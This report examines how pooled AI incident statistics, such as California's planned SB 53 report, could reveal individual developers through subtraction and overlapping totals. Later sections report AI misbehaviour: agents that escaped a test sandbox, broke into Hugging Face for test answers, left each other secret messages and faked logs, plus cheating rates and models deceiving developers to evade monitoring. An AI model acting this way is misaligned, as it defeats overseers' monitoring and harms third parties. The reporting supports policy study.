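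When tables divide incidents by type, severity or the country where they happened, any developer might have incidents in any cell, so subtracting one table from another tends to isolate a few incidents rather than a whole company. *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from population statistics, in which a statistical office publishes the same table for two slightly different versions of an area. The cells hold between 39 and 140 people, but subtracting one table from the other leaves five people, who live in the strip between the two boundaries.

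In another of the handbook's examples, which doesn't involve a map, one table shows six men working under 20 hours a week and another shows seven working under 25 hours. Exactly one man must therefore work between 20 and 24 hours. An incident table could reveal too much in the same way if the publisher counted incidents affecting fewer than 1,000 users in one edition of a report and fewer than 1,500 in the next. The difference might be a single incident that affected 1,200 users, which a reader might recognise from the news.

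To attribute incidents to a developer, the attacker needs to know which developers could have caused them. If only A sells its product in Japan, a cell showing six incidents in Japan reveals that A had at least six. This reveals less than A's full count, but it may be all a Japanese regulator wants to know.

Checking each table separately misses these problems. Giessing's *Overview of methods for Statistical Disclosure Control of Census Frequency Tabular Data* describes a table of non-immigrants by age and sex and a table of schoolchildren by school type and sex. Neither has any risky cells, but the difference between suitable sums from the two tables gives the number of immigrants aged 5 to 20, which may be very low in a small town. The statistical office never planned to publish that number, so nobody checked it. *Statistical Data Privacy* (Slavković and Seeman, 2022) describes this as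 a general weakness of traditional disclosure control, because the risk of publishing two releases may be hard to calculate even if the risk of each is known.

The publisher can test each new total against its own past totals, but that won't cover totals from other organisations. Suppose the Frontier Model Forum and the companies under the White House accord both published incident totals for the same quarter, using the same definition. Subtracting the accord total from the Forum total would cancel out the companies in both groups, leaving the combined figure for Microsoft and Amazon minus the combined figure for Nvidia and SpaceX. This wouldn't expose any single company's figure unless the other three had published their own counts.

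### Averages, rates, maxima and variances

Publishing an average instead of a total offers no protection if readers know how many developers it covers. OpenDP's *Differencing Attack*, a tutorial from a privacy software project, demonstrates this with the incomes of 1,000 Californians. Multiplying the average income by 1,000 gives the total. Multiplying the average that excludes one person by 999 gives the total for everyone else, and the difference between the two totals is that person's income.

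Averages rounded to one decimal place can still reveal one developer's exact count. In the second quarter, the seven developers averaged 9.7 incidents and the original six averaged 9.8. The only whole-number totals that give these rounded averages are 68 and 59, so the reader again finds that G had exactly 9 incidents. If the publisher rounded both averages to 10, G could have had anything from 4 to 16.

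An exact average can also undo protection elsewhere in a table. Hundepool and colleagues consider an office that alters each count of people by at most 2 but publishes the true average ages. The altered counts are 9 and 14 for two groups and 19 for both together. Six combinations of true counts are possible, but only 8, 12 and 20 are consistent with the averages. With these counts, a reader can also calculate the sum of the ages in each group.

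Success rates in red-teaming are averages too, because each is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Suppose testers made 1,900 attempts on the original six developers' models and 3.0 per cent succeeded, while in the same quarter they made 2,200 attempts on all seven developers' models and 3.4 per cent succeeded. Then 57 attacks must have succeeded against the original six and 74 or 75 against all seven, so G's models failed in 17 or 18 of 300 attempts, or about 6 per cent. Without the numbers of attempts, a reader could tell only that G's rate was above 3.4 per cent, because adding G raised the average to that level.

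A maximum reveals one developer's figure directly. If the publisher reports a maximum of 40 incidents, readers need only work out which developer had 40. In the invented pool, they would probably guess A if it has by far the most users. A change in the maximum can also expose a newcomer. If the maximum had jumped from 40 to 95 in the quarter when G joined, most readers would attribute the 95 to G.

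The variance measures how widely the contributions are spread, and its square root is the standard deviation. Calculating the variance involves the sum of the squared contributions, and the databases that Denning and colleagues studied answered queries about such sums. For a small pool, the variance gives an attacker a powerful second equation to use with the total against a company.

The first-quarter figures have a standard deviation of 14.3, if the publisher divides by six when averaging the squared differences. From this and the total of 56, a reader can calculate that the squares of the six contributions add up to between 1,742 and 1,758. The largest contribution must be below 42, because 42² is already 1,764. It can't be 38 either, because the other five developers would then share 18 incidents. The squares would add up to 1,768 if one of those developers had all 18, which is too high,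 and to at most 1,734 otherwise, which is too low. Any value below 38 also makes the sum too low, so the largest contribution was 39, 40 or 41. From the total alone, a reader could only tell that it was between 10 and 56.

### Hidden rosters and loose definitions

A publisher can make these attacks harder by not naming the contributors. If G joined just as B left, the second-quarter total would be 57. A reader who didn't know the roster would see the total go from 56 to 57 and assume little had changed.

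Such secrecy is hard to maintain. Members may announce that they have joined, and the publisher may accidentally reveal the number of contributors. For example, if it publishes a total of 68 and an average of 9.7, there must be seven contributors. A reader who knows that the number rose from six to seven still has to identify the new member, but only a few companies develop advanced AI models, and fewer still would be likely to join in a given quarter.

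Loose definitions also make the attack less accurate. If the publisher began counting near-misses in the second quarter, the total might rise to 80, and subtracting 56 would give 24 for G. An attacker who didn't know about the change would be badly wrong, but so would anyone else who compared the two quarters. Vagueness therefore protects contributors by making the statistic less useful. If the publisher explained the change and gave totals under both the old and new definitions, the attacker would regain much of the lost accuracy.

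A loose definition also doesn't prevent someone from recovering the number that G submitted. If two totals for the same quarter differ only in whether they include G, the difference is 9, whatever each developer counted. G's 9 incidents may not be comparable to B's 11, but journalists and customers may draw conclusions before finding out.

### A test with limited census statistics

These examples use invented numbers, and most published attacks assume that the attacker has many answers. *Automated Privacy Risk Estimation of Limited Fixed Aggregate Statistics* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2026) tests a case closer to a fixed bulletin, in which the attacker can't choose queries and sees fewer statistics than there are people in the data. An earlier version appeared in 2025 under the name of the attack, *DeSIA*.

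The researchers used records that the US Census Bureau had already altered for privacy and treated them as the confidential data. They took ten census blocks with more than 4,540 residents each and used a tenth of each block, at least 454 people, as a private dataset. For each dataset, they published counts drawn at random from 15 standard tables, such as sex by age, with about one count for every four people. The attacker knew a target's age, sex and race, knew that nobody else in the dataset shared all three, and wanted to learn whether the target was Hispanic.

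A person's other characteristics can reveal their answer even if nobody publishes any statistics. To measure only what the published counts revealed, the researchers therefore replaced each person's true answer with the result of a coin toss. When they kept the true answers, a simple model trained on the rest of the block could predict them almost perfectly without seeing any published counts.

The attacker first uses a solver to find a set of records that fits all the published counts, and checks whether the target is Hispanic in it. The solver then searches for another set that also fits but gives the opposite answer for the target. If there isn't one, the attacker knows the answer for certain. Otherwise, the attacker generates 20,000 artificial datasets, calculates the same counts for each, and trains a statistical model to predict the target's answer from the counts.

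Given one Hispanic and one non-Hispanic person at random, the attack could tell which was which 75 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the best earlier method and 50 per cent for guessing. Some people were at much greater risk than others. When the researchers allowed the attack to mislabel only one in 1,000 non-Hispanic people, it still correctly identified 14 per cent of the Hispanic people. An attacker with no real records to learn from did almost as well, scoring 72 per cent and 10 per cent on the same two measures. Adding random noise to the counts made the attack less accurate, but it still worked at noise levels where earlier methods had begun to fail.

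Mao and colleagues also tested how the risk grows as an office publishes more tables. With only the table of sex by age, the attack scored 52 per cent, no better than guessing. Adding the same table for Hispanic people alone raised the score to 64 per cent, and a third related table raised it to 69 per cent. These results support the argument that overlap is dangerous, but less strongly than they seem to, because the first table contains no information about who is Hispanic and the attack could hardly have succeeded with it alone. They don't show that a single table is safe when it includes the confidential characteristic.

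The study's success rates don't carry over to companies, because in a pool as small as the invented one, which totals the publisher releases matters far more than how many. The invented pool has one total for six developers, not far below the study's one statistic for every four people, and from that total alone A's figure could be anything from 0 to 56. A second total, for B to F, would reveal A's exact figure.

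The attack's second step would also be hard to repeat. The researchers could generate thousands of realistic datasets because census records describe many similar people. Nobody has records of thousands of AI developers that would show how incidents usually divide among them. An attacker would have to assume a division, perhaps based on each company's number of users, and the accuracy of the estimate would depend on that assumption.

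The solver is much better suited to fixed totals. It needs only the published totals and a list of who is in each one, not a model of the industry. Searching for every set of figures that fits is easier for six developers than for 454 people. It can even be done by hand, as in the examples above, which used two tables to find that A had between 40 and 42 incidents and a standard deviation to find that the largest contribution was between 39 and 41. A publisher could run the same search before each release to see how narrow a range the release would leave for each contributor's figure.

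## What can a participating developer work out about its rivals?

A developer in the pool can learn more from a total than an outsider can, because it can subtract its own contribution. In the first quarter of the invented pool, B subtracts its own 12 incidents from the total of 56 and finds that the other five developers had 44 between them. A had 40 of those, so if B guesses that all 44 were A's, it is only 10 per cent too high.

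Statistical offices that release survey data about people usually assume that an attacker doesn't know who was in the sample (Shlomo, 2021, *Statistical Disclosure Control and Developments in Formal Privacy*). Even if a released record exactly matches the attacker's neighbour, it may belong to someone similar. AI developers in a pool don't have this protection, because there are few of them and they know each other.

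Hundepool and colleagues write that, for business statistics, statistical offices assume the attacker is a competitor or someone else who knows the industry well. They give the hypothetical example of a region with 51 mining companies, one of which has 99 per cent of the turnover. A mining company in the next region may not be able to name all 51, but it will know which one is the largest. It can then use the regional total as a close estimate of that company's turnover, because the other 50 add only 1 per cent.

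If A and B were the only contributors, the total would be 52, and each could find the other's exact figure by subtracting its own, though an outsider couldn't tell how the 52 incidents were split. Offices that want to prevent only exact disclosure therefore tend to require at least three contributors, a test known as the *minimum frequency rule*. With three contributors, nobody can find another's exact figure by subtraction unless two of them combine what they know or one of the other figures is already public.

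### The p% rule

B's estimate of A's figure was 10 per cent too high. To decide whether a total is safe to publish, a publisher needs to know whether any other developer could estimate A's figure, or anyone else's, more accurately.

Call the total X and the contributions x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, from largest to smallest. When contributor i subtracts its own figure from the total, it gets an upper estimate for contributor j, because nobody can have a negative number of incidents. The estimate is too high by the sum of everyone else's contributions. As a fraction of the true figure, the error is:

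(X − xᵢ − xⱼ) / xⱼ

The numerator is smallest when i and j are the two largest contributors, because subtracting their figures removes the most from X. The denominator is largest when the target is the largest contributor. The closest estimate any contributor can make is therefore the second-largest contributor's estimate of the largest contributor's figure, so a publisher needs to check only that case.

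| Developer making the estimate | Own incidents | Upper estimate for A | Excess over A's 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 12 | 44 | 10% |
| C | 2 | 54 | 35% |
| D or E | 1 | 55 | 37.5% |
| F | 0 | 56 | 40% |

F has nothing to subtract, so its upper estimate is the same as an outsider's. A can also estimate B's figure as 56 − 40 = 16, which is 33 per cent too high.

Under the *p% rule*, a total is unsafe if the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest to within p per cent:

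X − x₁ − x₂ < (p / 100) × x₁

In the invented pool, the left side is the four incidents at C, D, E and F. If p is 10, the right side is also 4, so the total barely passes. It would fail if p were 15. The publisher has to choose p by deciding how close an estimate must be to do harm, which depends on how sensitive the figures are.

Hundepool and colleagues call it "absolutely essential" to keep p confidential. Suppose the publisher announces that p is 10 and then releases the total of 56. B can infer that the total passed the test, so C, D, E and F together had at least a tenth as many incidents as A. B also knows that A and these four had 44 in total, so A had at most 44 ÷ 1.1 = 40. Announcing p therefore lowers B's upper estimate from 44 to 40, which is A's exact figure, although B can't rule out that A had fewer.

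### What the second-largest developer already knows

An upper estimate is useful to B only if B has reason to think it is close. From the total alone, B can't rule out that A had 24 incidents and C had 20. But B probably has a rough idea of how many incidents the smaller developers had, and the *prior-posterior rule* accounts for this knowledge.

The rule assumes that, before publication, the second-largest contributor can estimate the combined figure for all the smaller ones to within q per cent. If q is 50 and the smaller developers had four incidents, B's estimate for them is between two and six. B subtracts this from 44 and puts A between 38 and 42, within 5 per cent of the true figure.

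Any error B makes about the smaller developers becomes an equal error about A, in the opposite direction. The total is therefore unsafe if q per cent of the smaller contributions is less than p per cent of the largest, or:

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p / q) × x₁

With p at 10 and q at 50, the right side is 8, so the invented pool fails, although it passed the p% rule with the same p. The p% rule is the special case in which q is 100. In that case, B's estimate for the smaller developers could be anything from zero to eight, which puts A's figure between 36 and 44. Only the ratio of p to q matters, so a publisher can get the same protection by leaving q at 100 and raising p to 20.

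Setting q for AI developers would be largely guesswork. B may know roughly how many users C has, but not how C defines or looks for incidents. That uncertainty protects A in the first quarter, but after several quarters of totals, B may have a much better idea of what is normal for the smaller companies.

### Dominance rules

Some offices look at how much of the total the largest contributors supply. Under the *(n, k) dominance rule*, a total is unsafe if the n largest contributions exceed k per cent of it:

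x₁ + … + xₙ > (k / 100) × X

If n is 1 and k is 90, the invented pool passes because A supplies only 71.4 per cent of the total. This version of the rule does not account for what B knows. Hundepool and colleagues give a starker case in which the total is 100,000 and the two largest contributions are 50,000 and 49,000. The largest contributor supplies only half of the total, yet the second-largest can subtract its own figure from the total and estimate the largest contribution at 51,000, which is 2 per cent too high.

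Setting n to 2 fixes this. With some rearranging, the rule becomes:

X − x₁ − x₂ < ((100 − k) / 100) × X

The dominance rule has the same left side as the p% rule but compares it with the whole total instead of the largest contribution. An office can convert between the two by setting k to 10,000 / (100 + p), so a p of 10 corresponds to a k of about 90.9, and a k of 80 corresponds to a p of 25. Any total that passes the converted dominance rule also passes the p% rule, but some totals pass only the p% rule.

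The invented pool is one of them, because A and B together supply 92.9 per cent of the total. It fails the dominance rule with k at 90.9 but passes the p% rule with p at 10. B's 12 incidents make the total larger, so the smaller developers must contribute more incidents for the pool to pass the dominance rule. But B can subtract its own 12, so they don't affect how closely it can estimate A's figure. Hundepool and colleagues regard the extra strictness as overprotection and recommend the p% rule. A publisher would normally withhold a total that fails, so in a pool with only one total to publish, the choice of rule could decide whether readers get any statistic.

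### When developers combine their figures

If B and C share their figures, they can subtract 14 from the total and get 42 for A, which is 5 per cent too high. With D's help, the estimate falls to 41. If E joins as well, they get 40, which is correct, but they can't be certain until F joins, because F might have had some of those incidents. In a pool of any size, all the contributors but one can work out the last one's figure by subtracting their own figures from the total.

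The p% rule extends to these coalitions. If the publisher wants to protect the largest contributor against the next n − 1 working together, it treats the total as unsafe when:

X − x₁ − x₂ − … − xₙ < (p / 100) × x₁

For B and C together, the left side is 2. With p at 10, the right side is still 4, so the total of 56 is safe against B alone but unsafe against B and C.

Deciding how large a coalition to plan for is harder. To prevent exact disclosure, a publisher needs at least two more contributors than the largest coalition it expects, so guarding against a pair takes at least four. Hundepool and colleagues doubt that a minimum above three normally makes sense, because a statistical office rarely knows which companies' figures someone could combine. They describe a total over 100 companies, 99 of which are listed on the stock market and must publish the same figures. Anyone can subtract those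 99 figures from the total to find the last company's, but it would be absurd to require 101 contributors everywhere because of this one case.

This objection is weaker for a pool of six. A national statistics office may have thousands of cells to check, but the publisher of a single total knows every contributor and can test each possible coalition. A has five rivals, so only ten pairs could work together against it.

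Rivals also have reasons not to collude. B and C would have to show each other the figures they joined the pool to protect, and their lawyers would probably object. A more likely threat is someone who already has several companies' contributions. Hundepool and colleagues mention a financial adviser who works for three of four companies. For AI developers, an auditor, an insurer or a law firm with several clients in the pool might be in the same position.

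Common ownership has the same effect. If one parent company owned both B and C, it could subtract 14 without asking anyone. The publisher should therefore add up all contributions from the same corporate group and count the group as one contributor before applying a rule.

### Totals of zero and one

The rules above come from statistics such as turnover, where a contribution might be in the millions and a percentage is a sensible measure of error. Percentages can be misleading for small counts. D had one incident, so a guess of two is off by 100 per cent. The p% rule would treat that as a poor estimate, even though a rival that made it would have learned almost everything that matters about D. F had no incidents, so the percentage error of any guess about it is undefined.

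A total of zero reveals that every contribution was zero, yet all three kinds of rule would allow it to be published. The pool has six contributors, and zero is neither more than k per cent of zero nor less than p per cent of zero. A publisher needs a separate rule for this case.

Some developers would be happy for readers to know that they had no incidents, especially serious ones. Others might worry that a regulator would take a zero as a sign that they weren't looking for incidents. The publisher should agree with contributors on whether to publish zero totals before the figures come in, since a developer that objects only after seeing a zero total reveals its reason for objecting.

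If the total is one, the developer responsible can tell that nobody else had an incident. The other five each learn that one of their rivals had one, but not which. Outsiders know only that each developer had none or one, unless a news report points to the company. The p% rule catches a total of one, because nothing remains once the publisher subtracts the two largest contributions, which are one and zero.

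A developer whose own figure equals the total knows that every other developer had zero. If D had three incidents and the total were three, D would know the exact figures of all five others. This is more likely to happen when a publisher divides incidents by type and severity. The invented pool's 56 incidents might include only one or two that injured someone, and developers would most want to hide the origin of those.

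Changes in counts cause a different problem because they can be negative. Between the first and second quarters, B's count fell by one while the original six developers' total rose by three. If the publisher releases only that rise, B can work out that the others' counts rose by four overall. This doesn't put an upper limit on A's rise, since another developer's count might have fallen sharply. Hundepool and colleagues suggest using a lower p for figures that can be negative, or even going back to a minimum number of contributors.

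### When developers publish their own figures

Once a developer publishes its figure, anyone can subtract it from the pooled total. If A announced that it had 40 incidents, outsiders would know that the other five developers had 16 between them. C could also subtract its own two and estimate B's figure at 14, which is 17 per cent too high. Before the announcement, the best estimate any single rival could make of B's figure was A's estimate of 16, which is 33 per cent too high.

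The publisher should therefore apply its rules to what remains after readers subtract all the public figures. This test is stricter than the one statistical offices use when a company consents to a risky total but doesn't announce its own figure. If A had only consented, the publisher would need to protect B only from A's estimate of 16, and the total would pass with p at 25. After A's announcement, the total would fail because C can estimate B's figure to within 17 per cent.

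Each further announcement shrinks the pool. If A, C, E and F all publish their figures, which add up to 43, the remaining 13 incidents belong to B and D, and either can find the other's count by subtracting its own from 13. If D then published its count too, everyone could work out that B had 12, even though B had kept its promise of confidentiality to the others.

Reports of child sexual abuse material are a real example of a total that comes mostly from a few named companies. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearinghouse, receives these reports from companies through its CyberTipline. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* cites press figures for the first half of 2025. NCMEC received 485,000 reports marked as related to generative AI, including 380,000 from Amazon and 75,000 from OpenAI, so all the other companies together filed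 about 30,000.

These figures are public, but they show how little a total alone would have hidden. If NCMEC had published only the 485,000, OpenAI could have subtracted its own 75,000 and concluded that Amazon filed at most 410,000. That limit is only about 8 per cent above Amazon's actual figure, so the total would have failed the p% rule with p at 10. It would still have passed the dominance rule with n at 1 and k at 90, because Amazon filed 78 per cent of the total.

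Even a vague description can reveal a lot about a dominant contributor. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) reported that AI-related reports had risen at least fifteenfold in 2025 and that "the vast majority" came from Amazon. NCMEC had counted 67,000 such reports in 2024, so the 2025 total was at least a million. Even if "vast majority" meant just over half, Amazon must have filed more than 500,000. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* put the total at 1.5 million and Amazon's share at more than 1.1 million.

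EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) gives a second total for the same year, using NCMEC data cited by Childlight, a child safety institute. This total is about 1.1 million below the 1.5 million total, which suggests that it leaves out Amazon's reports. A reader who knew that this was the only difference could have estimated Amazon's figure by subtraction, even if it had never been published.

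More contributors would not necessarily have helped. According to NCMEC, just over 300 companies filed CyberTipline reports of any kind in 2025, and five of them accounted for more than 75 per cent of the reports.

### Whether the published figures match

Subtraction works only if the company's figure and the pooled total count the same things. The CyberTipline figures nearly meet this condition, because the total is made up of the reports that companies file. OpenAI may send several reports about one user or one image, and it includes follow-up reports in its count, but this doesn't affect the subtraction as long as NCMEC counts them the same way. If some of OpenAI's 75,000 reports weren't marked as related to generative AI, though, the other companies must have filed more than 30,000 of the reports that were marked that way.

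Even when the subtraction is right, readers can misunderstand the result. Pfefferkorn explains that Amazon's 380,000 reports came from scanning its training data for matches with known abuse material. Amazon said that none of the reports involved AI-generated images, but many people thought they did. Amazon had also set the scan to flag doubtful matches, so many of the reports were false alarms. Companies had been ticking the same "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's form for different reasons.

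Companies' own transparency pages are usually a worse match for a pooled incident count. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It can act against users who break its usage policy, terms of service or rules on which regions it serves, so the number may include people who only tried to use the product from the wrong country. A developer could not sensibly subtract these bans from a total of safety incidents, but could subtract them from a pooled total of banned accounts if that total did not depend on the other companies' rules about whom to ban.

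Shared reporting templates make subtraction easier. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) comes with figures in templates that EU rules require. If a pool used the same categories and reporting periods, readers could subtract from its totals the figures of every company that had already published a completed template.

Some companies publish ranges instead. Anthropic says it received between 0 and 99 national security letters, orders and directives in 2024. If Anthropic and five other developers had a pooled total of 150 such requests, a reader could conclude only that the other five together received between 51 and 150.

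Outside testers also publish results for named developers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, lists how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. These rates come from Gray Swan's own tests, so a reader can't subtract them from a total of incidents or successful attacks that developers counted themselves.

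Two testers' results may not match each other either. Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. UK AISI counts a model as cheating when it goes outside a task's scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. UK AISI describes its results as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

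The tracker also includes a pooled count of 157,308 successful attacks in 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. Gray Swan's newest public contest covered 24 models, and Gray Swan names the hardest to break, where 0.3 per cent of attempts succeeded, and the easiest, where 11.4 per cent did. The pooled count and the named rates therefore cover different sets of models. Even if the sets matched, a reader would need the number of attempts on each model to turn its rate into a count.

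B could still use such rates to improve its guess about the smaller developers. If outside tests found that C's and D's models rarely misbehaved, B might assume that few of the 44 incidents were theirs and that most were A's. B could be wrong, because a model that does well in tests can still cause many incidents if enough people use it.

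## Could California's anonymised incident report identify a developer?

From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about serious AI incidents. The report is the closest real case to the invented pool, because several competing developers will each supply incidents and readers will see only the combined result.

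### What developers must report

The duty falls on *frontier developers*, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report every *critical safety incident*, which can be any of four events:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
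3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

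Deception is the only kind of incident that can qualify without anyone suffering harm. The bill was once broader, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the restriction to actual harm among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. The yearly counts will therefore probably be very small, and a year with none is plausible.

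A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. The developer may file an amended report if it learns more. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES is required to review only the developers' reports.

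SB 53 exempts these reports from California's Public Records Act, so journalists can't obtain them through a public records request. The Legislature justified the exemption by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES and the Attorney General may still pass reports to legislators, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies.

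### How much protection the law gives

The yearly report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. Cal OES could use these limits to withhold details of how an attack worked, but it is much less clear that they would cover the fact that a company had an incident. The law doesn't define "anonymized", so Cal OES has to decide whether removing names is enough or whether it must also prevent readers from working out which companies were involved.

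SB 53's section on reports sets no minimum number of contributors, but nothing in it stops Cal OES from adopting one. The Attorney General must produce a similar yearly report on warnings from developers' employees. The law explicitly bars that report from including information that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, but has no matching provision for a developer's identity.

The format of California's yearly anonymised report is still unknown. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of required reports, gives a first due date of 1 January 2027 and shows no filing. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explains how to submit an incident but gives no format for the report. *Trust but Verify* (2026), the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's guide to carrying out the law, lists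 the handling of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks.

Cal OES hasn't given a public count either. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether the reporting portal had received anything. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES gave no number but replied that the agency was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on recent incidents, according to the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

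The number of developers behind the figures is also uncertain, because SB 53 creates no public register of them. The duty to report incidents applies to smaller frontier developers as well as large ones, although CalMatters (2025) described the law as targeting only companies with $500 million in annual revenue. That revenue floor applies to some other duties, such as publishing a safety framework, and to the fines for failing to report an incident. Some well-known developers may not have used enough computing power to be covered. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell below the computing threshold. Since the Future of Life Institute's index graded nine leading developers, a pool of three to ten seems a reasonable guess.

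### Four formats the report could take

Suppose three of the six invented developers each report one critical safety incident in a year. Developer A loses control of a released model, someone is injured as a result, and newspapers name A. Developers B and C each discover that an unreleased model deceived them to avoid monitoring, and neither case becomes public. Cal OES could report the year's incidents in several ways.

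| Format | What readers would see |
|---|---|
| Yearly total | 3 |
| By incident type | Loss of control, 1; deception, 2; other types, 0 |
| By internal use | Internal, 2; not internal, 1 |
| Narrative | A short description of each incident, without names |

The single total reveals the least. Outsiders can use newspaper reports to match one incident to A, but the other two could belong to any of the six developers, including A. B can also subtract its own incident and learn that one of its five rivals had the third, but not which rival.

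A developer's identity would be harder to protect if the total were one. Unless the incident was a case of deception, it would involve a death, an injury or enormous damage, and newspapers would probably already have named the company. A total of zero would show only that Cal OES had reviewed no qualifying incident since its previous report. A developer might have missed an incident, decided that it didn't qualify, or reported it in late December, too late for Cal OES to review it before publishing the total.

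Splitting the total by type makes it easier to match incidents to news coverage, because readers know what kind of story to look for. The single loss-of-control incident now clearly matches the story about A. Readers learn little from this, since they already knew what had happened.

The two deception cases are more sensitive. Suppose a newspaper had reported a rumour that one of B's models had misled its engineers, and B had called it a minor fault. A reader who then sees two deception cases in the report may conclude that one was B's, and therefore that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the newspaper couldn't have shown. B might mind that far more than the rumour. But the reader could be wrong, because both cases might belong to other developers.

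The split by internal use reveals little on its own, but Cal OES might publish it beside the split by type, and readers could then combine the two like other overlapping tables. A reader who knows from the news that A's incident involved a released model can work out that it was the only one not associated with internal use, so both deception cases must be internal. Cal OES never published that fact, although it narrows the list of possible developers only slightly if most frontier developers use unreleased models internally.

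A narrative summary is the riskiest format, because the details can identify a company even without its name. Suppose Cal OES wrote that models had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broken into another company's website to find the answers. Readers who followed AI news in July 2026 would think of OpenAI. A vaguer summary, saying that models under test had entered another organisation's systems, would hide OpenAI, but only because it would also fit incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed soon afterwards.

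Dates would make matching easier in any of these formats. If Cal OES divided the total by quarter, a reader could compare each quarter's count with a few months of news. If Cal OES later amended its report and cut the year's total from three to two, readers would know that it had reclassified one case. If B had been publicly disputing the rumour about its model, many would assume that the case was B's.

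### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that OpenAI had been testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with its usual safety filters switched off. The models exploited an unknown software flaw to escape an isolated computing environment and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

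At the August hearing, Snow said that this incident had not met SB 53's reporting threshold, though someone reading an anonymous list of California's serious incidents for 2026 would expect to find it there. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the only category that might apply was deception.

Arnold and Llerena found each part of that category open to argument. In July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena thought the exception for evaluations arguably didn't apply, because the test was meant to elicit hacking only on a set task, not against a real company. KQED, however, reported that the exception covered the test. The hardest part to satisfy was a materially increased catastrophic risk, since the harm was limited and far from mass casualties.

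More evidence emerged after Snow's statement. METR investigated and found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the news site Mission Local. These findings make it easier to argue that the agents used deception, but they don't settle whether the incident demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. A Cal OES spokesperson, asked about the case, told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

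Suppose the first yearly report contains one incident. Many readers would assume it was the Hugging Face break-in and attribute it to OpenAI. If Cal OES has kept to its position, they would be wrong, and the incident might belong to a developer nobody suspects. OpenAI could deny that the incident was its own, but this would leave fewer candidates, and each further denial would put more pressure on the company that reported it.

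If the report contains no incidents, readers could wrongly conclude that 2026 was uneventful. Snow told the same hearing that AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorised access to real businesses' systems. He acknowledged that the state knew about these cases because the companies had disclosed them voluntarily.

News coverage is also skewed towards companies that look for problems and disclose them. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. In late July, KQED named Meta among the developers that had disclosed nothing similar, and cautioned that this didn't mean nothing had happened. Less than three weeks later, Meta was on Snow's list. A reader who used the news in July to identify the developer behind an anonymous incident would have considered OpenAI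 and Anthropic and ruled out Meta.

### Overlapping totals from other governments

Other governments are also collecting reports, so an attacker might be able to subtract one government's total from another's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have enacted their own frontier AI laws, which include incident reporting. According to Arnold and Llerena, all three states define a critical safety incident identically. This is the best case for an attacker because the totals would count the same kind of event at many of the same companies.

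Suppose New York also published a yearly total, and California reported four incidents and New York three. If a reader knew that the two states covered the same companies, except that only California covered developer G, the difference would suggest that G had one incident.

Different reporting deadlines could produce the same difference. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives New York's deadline as 72 hours. If a developer discovered an incident on 20 December, New York would have to receive the report by 23 December, but California might not receive it until 4 January, so the two states could count the incident in different years. Adding up several years would remove most of these timing differences, because an incident missing from one year's total would appear in the next. A company covered in only one state would keep adding to the gap.

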